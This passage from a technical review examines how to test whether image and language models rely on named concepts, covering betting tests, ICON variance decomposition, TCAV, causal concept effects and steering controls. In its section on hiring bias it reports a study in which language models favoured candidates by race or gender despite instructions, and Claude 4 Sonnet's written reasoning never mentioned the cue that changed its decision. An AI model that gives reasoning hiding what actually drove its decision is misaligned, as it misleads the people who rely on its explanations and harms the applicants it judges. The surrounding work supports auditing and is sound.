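A perfect test could score badly on AwA2, because it is scored against annotations that describe the animals rather than the model. Teneggi and Sulam reason that concepts absent from a species should be irrelevant to the model's predictions for it. But their null hypotheses are two-sided, as they point out when explaining why they ignore the signs of the bottleneck model's weights. Photographs with a high score for "spots" tend to show leopards or dalmatians and should get low zebra scores. "Spots" would then be important for "zebra" under the definition of global marginal importance. A high rank from SKIT would be correct, but it would count as a mistake in the f1 score.

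An attribute can also be present but irrelevant to the model's prediction. Zebras live in groups and come from the Old World, but a model may recognise them by their stripes alone.

The annotations are even less suited to evaluating c-SKIT. The ten present attributes for lions include "meat", "meat teeth", "hunter", "stalker" and "fierce". If the scores for these are strongly correlated, a correct conditional test may leave out several of them, as it would with near-synonyms. So c-SKIT's lower f1 score doesn't show that it works less well than SKIT.

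Marginal importance could be checked more directly by computing the correlation between a model's zebra score and each concept score over all 7,481 test photographs, then seeing whether SKIT ranks strongly correlated concepts first. This would miss dependence without correlation, but it would compare SKIT's ranking with a measure of the dependence it is supposed to detect. The random-number check described earlier would show how often the tests give false positives. Teneggi and Sulam report neither check for the photographs.

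*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same kind of answer key. It ranks each image's concepts by multiplying each concept's score by its weight in a linear classifier. The top concept was present in only about 55% of correctly classified images and 49% of all test images. This is a problem for anyone who expects an explanation to list what is in the picture. The concept scores may be inaccurate, or the classifier may be responding to a concept's absence, and the annotations are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

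### Individual bird photographs

The highest scores come from the CUB dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of birds. Annotators marked 312 attributes for each photograph, such as "has orange bill", and recorded how sure they were. Teneggi and Sulam ran x-SKIT on 100 photographs, ten from each of ten species, and tested seven present and seven absent concepts per photograph. They counted a concept as important if the test rejected the null hypothesis in more than 5% of that concept's 100 runs.

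| Other concepts held fixed | f1 score | Rank agreement | Agreement on which concepts are important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 95% |

x-SKIT does much better than calling all 14 concepts important, which would give an f1 score of 0.67. Teneggi and Sulam expected the drop to 0.88, because a single concept adds less when more of the others are fixed.

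However, the annotations provided both the concept scores and the correct answers used to judge the results. Teneggi and Sulam call this an oracle and say they used it to evaluate x-SKIT by itself. The experiment therefore doesn't check whether a model's concept directions measure "orange bill" correctly, which an audit without annotations would depend on.

The choice of concepts also helps explain the high score. The seven present concepts were the ones most over-represented in the bird's species compared with all birds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of cardinals have a certain red marking and 5% of all birds do. Cardinals make up about 0.5% of the dataset, but 9% of the photographs with the marking. When x-SKIT fixes the marking as present, it draws from photographs with a much higher share of cardinals, so the cardinal scores rise. The seven absent concepts were chosen at random.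 If 5% of all birds have one of these and no cardinal does, fixing it as absent raises the share of cardinals from 0.50% to only 0.53%, which a test with 200 rounds would be unlikely to detect.

Any classifier that recognises cardinals would produce this pattern, whichever features it uses. A classifier that relied on the crest and ignored colour would still make the red marking look important, because photographs with the marking are more likely to show cardinals. The results for the individual models fit this explanation. BLIP classified about 76% of the photographs of these ten species correctly, and the largest CLIP model 97%, yet x-SKIT scored 0.92 for both when it held one other concept fixed. The score of 0.93 therefore shows that x-SKIT can detect which attributes go with a species when given the exact attributes, but it is weak evidence about which attributes a particular model relies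 on.

### Agreement between models

The third dataset, Imagenette, has 13,394 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, such as "church" and "gas pump", and no concept annotations. To choose concepts, Teneggi and Sulam used SpLiCe, a method that approximates an image's embedding with a short weighted list of words. They kept the top 20 words after removing those that overlap with class names. Without annotations to check the results against, they could only measure how well the eight models agree.

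Agreement between models was somewhat higher under SKIT (0.51) and c-SKIT (0.54) than under the bottleneck model (0.45). The standard deviations are about 0.2, so the methods' scores overlap widely across classes and pairs of models. On AwA2, the gap between SKIT and the bottleneck model was larger, at 0.14. Teneggi and Sulam suggest that vision-language models may have similar dependence structures despite differences in size and training. This is plausible because all eight models classify these photographs almost perfectly and so give similar predictions.

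Rankings can agree across models without being correct. A method that ranked concepts alphabetically would achieve a perfect agreement of 1. Models trained on similar pairs of images and captions can also share errors, for example if they all confuse a concept with the background it usually appears against. c-SKIT's rankings could also agree partly because of its sampler. As the previous section explained, an inaccurate sampler lets the bettor profit from correlations among the concepts, and these correlations are probably similar across models.

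For x-SKIT, Teneggi and Sulam used two photographs per class. They tested 14 concepts on each photograph, ten that SpLiCe found in it and the four with the lowest weights in the bottleneck model. Rank agreement was 0.59 with one other concept fixed, 0.56 with two and 0.53 with four. The text of the published paper gives 0.71 instead of 0.59, apparently by mistake, because 0.71 is the share of concepts for which two models agreed on importance. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many concepts tested as important for each model. If a random 80% of concepts tested as important for each model, the two models would agree on 68% of all concepts.

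Two models agreed on which concepts were important 71% of the time on Imagenette, compared with 96% on the bird photographs in CUB. Teneggi and Sulam give two reasons for the lower agreement. All eight models used the same human annotations as concept scores on CUB, while each model computed its own on Imagenette. The sampler also had to approximate the conditional distribution on Imagenette, whereas on CUB it could pick photographs that matched exactly. Most audits will resemble Imagenette in both respects, so its figures are a better guide to what an analyst can expect.

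Rankings were more stable with more data. When Teneggi and Sulam varied the number of samples on Imagenette, the top concepts kept their positions better than those lower down, and c-SKIT rankings changed more than SKIT rankings when samples were few. The top of a ranking is therefore more reliable than the order of the concepts further down.

### Replications and later comparisons

No other group seems to have published a replication of these experiments, or a comparison that uses SKIT, c-SKIT or x-SKIT as a baseline for explaining a model by concepts. The October 2026 paper *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* discusses these tests as earlier work and criticizes them for correcting for multiple testing only across a small set of concepts chosen in advance. This limits the tests' scope but is not evidence that their results are wrong.

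*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026) compares four other methods on the same skin cancer classifiers: its own audit, two implementations of TCAV, and a regression of the classifier's output on concept estimates and the image's average colour. As a control, it includes a classifier trained on shuffled labels, which would also be useful for betting tests. The study divides the largest concept effect for this classifier by the typical largest effect for the real melanoma classifiers, so a ratio near zero is good.

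The ratio was 0.023 for the study's own audit and 0.025 for the regression, against 0.834 and 0.889 for the two versions of TCAV. Much of this gap came from the scale of the classifiers' outputs, which doesn't affect TCAV scores because they count how many predictions rise, not by how much. When the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the spread of its outputs, the regression's ratio rose from 0.025 to 0.45. The study therefore concludes that this single control did not separate the methods.

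SKIT might well fail such a control while working correctly. A network trained on shuffled labels still computes some function of the image, and its output can depend statistically on colour or texture. Whether this is a false positive depends on the definition. *ICON decomposition* (2026) uses the term when a method gives appreciable importance to a concept that the model's representation does not depend on. To apply a definition like this, researchers need networks whose dependence on a concept is known, for instance because someone planted a shortcut in the training data.

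## Does a significant result mean that the network uses the concept?

As the grass example showed, a test can correctly find that predictions vary with a concept the network ignores if that concept is correlated in the auditing data with something the network uses. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle classifier that ignores cars, which often appear with bicycles in street photographs.

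They demonstrated the problem with artificial pictures of a single coloured bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept being tested was colour. To measure the effect of colour, they recoloured each test bar and compared the network's outputs before and after.

| Share of red bars (horizontal / vertical) | Effect of recolouring | Difference in average output between red and green bars | TCAV score |
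|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the 60/40 split, the network ignored colour, but its average outputs for red and green bars still differed by about 0.2, because 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars were horizontal. SKIT would eventually, and correctly, report this dependence. The network also ignored colour when 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, yet the TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation caused this score. Another possible cause is that TCAV counts only whether each prediction rises along the concept direction, not by how much. As Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV*, this makes its scores unstable for concepts with almost no influence.

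A conditional test would give no reason to suspect colour if orientation were also on the list of concepts. Medical audits are harder because age, income, blood pressure and scanner settings are correlated with one another and often with the diagnosis.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

The August 2026 paper *ICON decomposition* proposes a method for such audits. Its aim is to find shortcuts, meaning features that help a network predict the training labels but have little to do with the condition itself, such as a ruler next to a skin lesion. ICON divides the variance of one layer's activations among all the listed concepts and the true outcome, without counting any part twice. It works in five steps:

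1. Standardise every unit in the layer, every concept and the outcome, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Use partial least squares (PLS) to find a weighted sum of the units and a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome that have the largest possible covariance. Both lists of weights must have length one.
3. Subtract from the units what their weighted sum explains, do the same for the concepts and outcome, and look for the next pair of sums in what remains. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two sets.
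4. For each pair, compute how much of the layer's variance the unit sum accounts for, and multiply it by R², the share of the unit sum's variance that the concepts and outcome explain in a regression.
5. Divide the result among the concepts and outcome. Sort them by their squared weights, add them to a regression one at a time, and give each the extra variance it explains.

Whatever remains is the unexplained share, so all the shares add up to 100%.

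The last step determines how the explained variance is divided between correlated concepts. Suppose a unit sum has a correlation of 0.8 with sex and 0.4 with income, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Sex has the larger weight, so it enters the regression first and explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance. Adding income explains no more of the variance, so income gets 0%. If income entered first, it would get 16% and sex would get 48%.

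No calculation can show which split is right, because the data don't determine which concept should get the shared variance. *ICON decomposition* presents its rule as a convention that reduces false positives when screening for shortcuts. The rule can also credit the wrong concept. Suppose a zebra score is the sum of two independent concepts, "stripes" and "hooves", and a third concept, "safari", tracks that sum with some noise. "Safari" could have a correlation of 0.89 with the zebra score, compared with 0.71 for each of the other two. ICON would then give "safari" 80% of the output's variance and leave 20% for the two concepts the network uses.

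### How well ICON finds shortcuts

The paper's simulation used small artificial images and 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the images. The researchers trained 90 networks and found the true shares by changing each concept in the program that generated the images. They measured a method's error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement.

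| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier inner layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (regression on one concept at a time) |
| Later inner layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Partial R² is the drop in explained variance when one concept is removed from a regression on all of them. It needed about 5,000 images to match ICON at the later inner layer, where ICON's error leveled off at about 250 images. ICON was also much less sensitive to correlations between concepts than linear probes, which are classifiers or regressions that predict a concept from the layer. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance of the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and at most 1.2 with ICON.

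These results favour ICON partly because it estimates shares of a layer's variance, which is how the true shares are defined. Probes and TCAV measure other things, and the paper notes that their errors come partly from the difference in scale.

In a second experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut in a public collection of skin images by adding a dark circular border, like the view through a microscope, to between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images. They trained one network on each version, and a clean network that never saw the border. They then audited the clean network on images in which the correlation between the border and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the border less than 1% importance in the last two layers every time, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%.

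For the networks trained with the border, ICON's figure at the output rose with the number of marked images and reached 43%. This is a share of only the explained variance, because the paper leaves out the unexplained part when it compares methods. The border did affect these networks. Removing it from the test images lowered the most affected network's balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over nine classes) by 7 percentage points. Only the melanoma images had changed, so the network's accuracy on melanomas must have fallen by about 60 percentage points.

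The researchers also applied ICON to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, with 30 concepts such as sex, income and scanner position. One network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while the linear probe also identified body mass index, past addiction and the outcome itself. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23 in these data, so guessing from sex alone would be right about 61% of the time. A network trained on a sample without that correlation reached only 53.3%. This supports the ICON result, but only indirectly, because it comes from a different network.

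The other network estimated age from a scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to true age and under 1% to a few other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status, sex, reaction time and income highly. To check whether the network used concepts like these as proxies for age, the researchers drew test groups in which a concept was no longer correlated with age. Relying on a proxy should have raised the network's error in these groups, but the average error changed by at most 0.07 years for the six concepts they could test this way. They couldn't test employment status, which the probe ranked highest, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

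They also ran the generalised covariance measure (GCM), a conditional independence test based on two regressions, on eight concepts. They found that the predictions depended on three of them, given age and the other concepts: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. ICON had attributed 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.1% of the variance to these three concepts. With 3,738 participants, the test could detect even these small dependences.

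### Variance in a layer is not effect on a prediction

A network can represent a concept strongly in an inner layer and discard it before the output. The simulation included 13 concepts that changed the images but were unrelated to the outcome. They accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance at the earlier inner layer, but 1% to 2% at the output. Even a perfect estimate for that inner layer would therefore assign most of the importance to concepts with almost no influence on the prediction.

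For this reason, *ICON decomposition* recommends following a concept through several layers. The microscope border appeared in the early layers of both the clean network and a network trained with the border, but it persisted to the output only in the network trained with it. Users who care only about predictions can look directly at the output, where partial R² did slightly better than ICON in the simulation.

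Even at the output, ICON only describes how predictions vary across the auditing data. It doesn't show what would happen if someone changed a concept, and the paper advises confirming ICON's findings with other tests.

### Changing a concept inside the network

We can find out whether a network uses a concept direction by editing the embedding and running the classifier head again. For a linear head, ŷ = w·h, and a concept direction c of length one, the three common edits have simple effects:

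| Edit | New embedding | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Add an amount δ of the concept | h + δc | δ(w·c) |
| Remove the direction | h − zc | −z(w·c) |
| Set the concept score to b | h − (z − b)c | −(z − b)(w·c) |

The concept score before the edit is z = c·h. If w·c = 0.2 and z = 3, adding 2 units raises the prediction by 0.4, removing the direction lowers it by 0.6, and setting the score to 1 lowers it by 0.4. With a nonlinear head, the change also depends on the embedding and the size of the edit, so the analyst has to compute the change for each input.

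The covariance matrix of the embeddings doesn't appear in these formulas, so correlations in the auditing data can't directly make an unused direction look important. They can do so indirectly, because the analyst usually learns the direction from correlated examples. In the earlier example, the prediction equals the stripes score h₁, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the grass score h₂. If we subtract the average embedding of images without grass from the average embedding of images with grass, the resulting direction is proportional to (0.6, 1), because grassy images also have more stripes. Moving one unit along this direction raises the prediction by 0.51, even though the network doesn't use grass.

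Whenever embeddings are normally distributed, the effect of moving along a difference-of-means direction is proportional to the covariance between the prediction and the concept score, so the intervention only repeats what a marginal test would find. A linear classifier trained on the same images would learn the direction (0, 1), which avoids the problem here, though classifier directions have their own weaknesses. Another solution is to choose examples that differ only in the concept.

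*ICON decomposition* describes an example of this effect from earlier work on celebrity portraits. The directions for "beard" and "necktie" were nearly the same because both occur almost only in pictures of men. Steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

### Removing a concept from a language model

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to identify a property such as part of speech from the output of the model's last layer, removed the directions the classifier used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

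Removing hundreds of directions could harm a model no matter what information they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Accuracy of the classifier | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
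| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The part-of-speech results are good evidence that the model uses this property, because removing information at random did much less damage than removing part of speech. A classifier could easily identify phrase starts from the layer, beating the 59% accuracy of always guessing the most common label, but removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use information about phrase starts only in earlier layers. Across all six properties, the classifier's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed the model's predictions, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

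The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT's embeddings have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. In a second control, the researchers gave the model the correct label for the removed property and retrained the final layer. This restored accuracy for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had taken out other information too.

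### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed concepts both in the input and inside the model. They gave language models real résumés, varied only the cues to race or gender, such as names, and asked whether to interview the candidate. All the prompts told the models to avoid bias. With simple prompts, the models treated the candidates almost equally. When the prompt also contained realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

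Because the résumés were otherwise identical, this shows that the models' decisions responded to the cues. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the cue, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The researchers then edited the activations of four open models. They computed directions for race and gender by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, using artificial texts with controlled variation in those attributes. At every layer and every word, they set the score along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The difference in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and was always below 2.5 afterward.

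Two further results suggest that these directions represent more than particular names. The researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni group, using historically Black colleges such as Howard and mostly white ones such as Georgetown. This also produced bias, and the same edit reduced it. In settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, so it didn't reduce bias by disrupting decisions in general.

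The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. Setting the race and gender scores to zero instead of to the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any score the models normally produce, so the unusual activations could have caused this failure. The failure therefore doesn't show that the models needed race and gender to read a résumé.

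### Controls for steering

Adding a concept direction to a language model's activations is called steering. If steering towards "honesty" makes answers more honest, the direction clearly affects behaviour, but if it makes them less honest, the result is harder to interpret. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard method shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, and attributes this partly to "sharp" directions, along which tiny changes cause large, erratic changes in behaviour. These directions made up only 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone moved behaviour the wrong way in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition. A wrong-way effect therefore may not come from the part of the vector that represents the concept.

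Whether a result is significant also depends on the control. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given weight vector, so a concept direction can easily beat it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which evaluates 23 steering methods, uses a stricter control, made by shuffling the examples between the "concept" and "no concept" groups before subtracting one group's average from the other's. The resulting direction is unrelated to the concept but tends to follow the directions in which real activations vary most.

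Errors in the estimated direction also affect the results of steering experiments. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model to use one vector per concept when it forms its predictions, so steering can add that vector instead of an estimated one. This approach doesn't help someone auditing an existing network.

Removing concepts can also reveal differences that association misses. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the concepts active when a language model answers directly with those active when it reasons in writing first. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across five models and four datasets, the two sets of concepts generally matched well, but this overlap alone would not show where the concepts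 affect the answer. When the researchers removed the shared concepts, the answer's probability fell by very different amounts depending on the layer, with the largest drops in the middle to late layers.

### Embeddings unlike any real input

An edited embedding may be one that no real input could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the embeddings of a class fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of one real embedding, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They also examined three common kinds of intervention in trained networks, including one that moves embeddings along a difference-of-means direction. In all three, the edited embeddings differed more from natural ones than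 natural ones differ from each other.

This is harmless if the later layers ignore the unusual part of the embedding. It is a problem if the edit activates a part of the network that real inputs never reach. Suppose the head is

ŷ = h₁ + max(0, h₂ − 5)

and the grass score h₂ is never above 4 in real images. The second term is then always zero, so grass has no effect on any real prediction. But if we take an image with a grass score of 4 and add 3, the prediction rises by 2, and we would wrongly conclude that the network uses grass. The reverse can also happen, when an edit gives the expected answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

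Grant and colleagues reduce the risk by training the intervention with a penalty that keeps edited embeddings close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty made the edited embeddings more natural without making the intervention less accurate. Simpler precautions are to keep edits within the range of scores seen in real data and to check whether small edits give proportionally small effects.

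### Changing the concept in the input

If an analyst changes the concept in the picture or text, the encoder produces the new embedding itself. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as

E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

where f(X) is the network's output and "do" means that somebody sets the concept to a value, rather than selecting inputs that already have it. Without "do", the formula gives the difference in average output between red and green bars in the experiment above.

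Recolouring a bar is easy, but most concepts in photographs are hard to change, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. In tests where they knew the true effect, the better of their two versions usually gave a close estimate. For example, it estimated 0.65 for an object pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers, where the true effect was 0.69. A generative model can also learn that cars and bicycles go together, so Goyal and colleagues recommend testing it on a meaningless concept that should have no effect. In their digit experiment, the estimated effect of such a concept was 0.003.

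People can also make the changes by hand. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had workers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect and keep the rest the same, which gave 15,089 texts in total. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating predicted by a BERT model by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75. Human readers' ratings of the same texts rose by 1.84 and 0.72. The model had apparently learned how much each aspect matters to people.

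Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, automated the process. For example, they wrote a causal model of job applicants, with rules for how gender influences education and how education influences the quality of the application. The language model GPT-4o turned each set of values into a personal statement. To change an applicant's gender, they recalculated everything that depends on it and generated a new statement with the same writing style and personal details.

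The resulting effect of gender therefore includes its effects on education and work experience. A model that responds only to education would still show an effect of gender. Karvonen and Marks measured only the effect of changing a cue to gender in an otherwise identical résumé. A lawyer investigating discrimination would need to know which effect an audit measured.

Toker and colleagues found that race, gender and age affected GPT-4o's judgements of applicants less than the causal model implied, and suggest that safety training is the reason. But when GPT-4o predicted whether a nurse would experience violence at work, race affected its predictions more than the causal model implied, and more than it affected those of any of the other four models.

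### The case for testing association

The methods can give conflicting results even for a simple network. The table below shows their results for the stripes and grass scores from the earlier example, h₁ and h₂, which are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. It leaves out the true outcome. The last column shows the results when the analyst leaves stripes off the list and tests grass alongside an unrelated concept.

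| Result for grass | ŷ = h₁ | ŷ = h₁ − 0.6h₂ | ŷ = h₁, stripes not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal test | dependent | independent | dependent |
| Conditional test | independent | dependent | dependent |
| ICON's share of the output | 0% | 36% | 36% |
| Effect of raising h₂ by 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Effect of moving 1 unit along a difference-of-means direction | +0.51 | 0 | +0.51 |

Raising h₂ itself is the only method that correctly shows whether the network uses the concept in every column, but it requires knowing exactly which direction represents grass. When the analyst has to estimate that direction, an intervention can mislead in the same cases as a marginal test.

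Tests of association also have advantages. They use only the embeddings of real inputs, so they can't activate parts of the network that real inputs never reach. They limit the false positive rate if their assumptions hold, whereas ICON's shares and the average effect of an edit are estimates that need a separate significance test. They also work for concepts that can't change independently of others. The definition of the causal concept effect assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, but Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, for instance if two concepts exclude each other.

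Comparing real examples can even predict the effects of interventions better than editing embeddings does. Toker and colleagues tested this with a method called matching. To estimate the effect of adding a headache to a patient's description, they looked for a similar description by a patient with a headache and compared the model's two predictions. Across their three datasets, the best version of matching had an average error of 0.34, where 0 is perfect. On the disease data, where they could compare all three approaches, the error was 0.36 for this version of matching, 0.65 for removing the concept from the embeddings, and 0.67 for asking a language model to rewrite the text. In *CEBaB*, a simple form of matching also did better than TCAV and most other methods.

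This is encouraging for conditional tests, which also compare inputs that are alike in other respects. But conditions in *LIBERTy* favoured matching, because the pool of examples came from the same program as the test texts, and the best version measured similarity with a model trained on the same task. In a hospital's records, patients with and without headaches may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Matching also differs from a conditional test in that it estimates the size of an effect, while a conditional test mainly shows whether there is a dependence.

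Association may be enough for an auditor comparing a system's decisions between groups, but someone deciding whether to use a skin cancer classifier at a new clinic also needs to know whether the classifier uses the concept. Suppose doctors at the old clinic placed rulers mainly next to suspicious lesions. A classifier that uses rulers and one that ignores them could both give higher malignancy scores, on average, to that clinic's photographs with rulers. If the new clinic never uses rulers, the first classifier may miss cancers that the second would catch. An analyst can tell them apart by covering the ruler in a sample of photographs and checking whether each classifier's scores change.

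## What if the right concept is missing or its direction is wrong?

An analyst can test a ruler's influence by covering it in the photograph, but must first think of the ruler as a possible influence. If "ruler" is missing from the list of concepts, the analyst won't test it and may attribute its influence to another concept. The same mistake can happen if "ruler" is on the list but its direction measures something else.

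### One unnamed feature, twenty significant concepts

A long list of concepts does not prevent this. Suppose a lesion classifier's malignancy score equals u, a measure of how close the camera was to the skin, which nobody listed. Doctors move closer to lesions that worry them, so each of 20 listed concepts, such as "irregular border", has a correlation of 0.6 with u. Apart from that the concepts are unrelated:

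zⱼ = 0.6u + 0.8eⱼ

Here u and the noise terms eⱼ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Once we know 19 of the scores, the variance of u falls from 1 to

1 / (1 + 19 × 0.36/0.64) ≈ 0.086

The 19 scores reveal most of u but not all of it, so the remaining score still adds information. Its partial correlation with the prediction, given the other 19, is

0.6 × √(0.086 / (0.36 × 0.086 + 0.64)) ≈ 0.21

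About 190 images give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size. An audit with 1,000 images would almost certainly find all 20 concepts conditionally important, even though the classifier uses none of them.

The prediction depends on each of the 20 scores given the others, so none of the 20 results is a false finding, and controlling the false discovery rate doesn't help. A high share of explained variance wouldn't show that the list is complete either. The 20 scores explain 92% of the prediction's variance here, so ICON's unexplained share would be only about 8%.

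### Does the vector for a word track what is in the picture?

Teneggi and Sulam took most of their concept directions for photographs from text encoders. This works only if the score for "beak" is higher when a beak is visible. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) checked this for parts of animals and buildings. It paired each part with a class that normally has it and a class that doesn't, and compared CLIP's average scores for three groups of images.

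| Dataset | Usual class, part visible | Usual class, part not visible | Other class, without the part | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the part scored higher than those with it. Random guessing would give 50%. The scores differ clearly between classes but hardly change with whether the part is visible. A test that uses such a direction would make the part appear important for the class mainly because the direction already measures the class. Parts are a hard case because they are often small, and the result may not hold for concepts such as "water" that fill much of a picture.

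*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared concept labels from CLIP with expert labels. CLIP's precision and recall were 53% and 58% for birds, 58% and 65% for celebrity faces, and 32% and 30% for computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around objects named in a text, reached 97% and 90% for birds, but its precision for the shapes was only 18%. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-generated pictures were too unlike the models' training images. Because label quality varies this much, an analyst should label a few hundred of the auditing images by hand and check each direction against them.

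This check is needed even when a model predicts classes accurately. In the same study, a bottleneck model trained on CLIP's scores recognised the target object among the coloured shapes with an f1 score of 0.96, even though the concept labels were poor. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from concepts that were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. As with the random directions discussed earlier, the names of the concepts made little difference to accuracy.

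Nonsense strings could serve as a control for betting tests too. If "psybxtfoxqxlw" gains wealth as fast as "stripes", the result for "stripes" is little evidence that stripes influence the prediction. Tapli and colleagues also propose checking the whole concept list by converting each image's standardised scores into shares that add up to 1 and computing their entropy. With 20 concepts, the entropy is 3.0 if all shares are equal and about 1.05 if one concept has 81% and the others 1% each. A relevant list should give lower entropy than a nonsense list, but this check can't show that one particular direction is wrong.

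Results can also depend on the wording. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), small changes that keep a text's meaning can move its vector across a decision boundary. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) gives an example in which a meaningless change to the caption switches CLIP's choice between "dog" and "frog". An analyst could average the vectors of several phrasings, provided she chooses the phrasings before seeing any results.

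### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, even though training should bring a picture and its caption together. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. One early explanation was that the two encoders start from different random weights and training never closes the distance.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) tested this with handwritten digits in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two encoders the same starting weights and trained them on differently altered copies of the same images, so there was no initial gap and no difference between pictures and text. A gap still opened as soon as training began if the temperature was low. The temperature controls how strongly the training loss responds to small differences in similarity, and CLIP's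 fell from 0.07 to 0.01 during training. Mager and colleagues explain that the loss rewards low similarity between mismatched pairs, which the encoders can achieve by shifting their two sets of outputs away from each other.

They changed the loss to also include mismatched pairs from the same encoder. When they fine-tuned CLIP with this loss, the gap shrank and accuracy rose on all four image datasets they tried. Moving the two groups of embeddings closer together after training is less reliable. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that this steadily reduces the gap on ten datasets but eventually lowers accuracy. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* also found inconsistent effects.

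For a concept test, a constant gap is harmless in itself. Adding the same vector to every image embedding adds the same number to all of a concept's scores, which doesn't affect their dependence on the prediction. A component that all text vectors share can do more damage. In Teneggi and Sulam's photograph experiments, the classifier head is a text vector too. Let m be the average text vector, and write the head as w = m + w′ and a concept direction as c = m + c′. Suppose that m·h, w′·h and c′·h are uncorrelated, with variances 0.25, 1 and 1. The prediction and the concept score then have a correlation of

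0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

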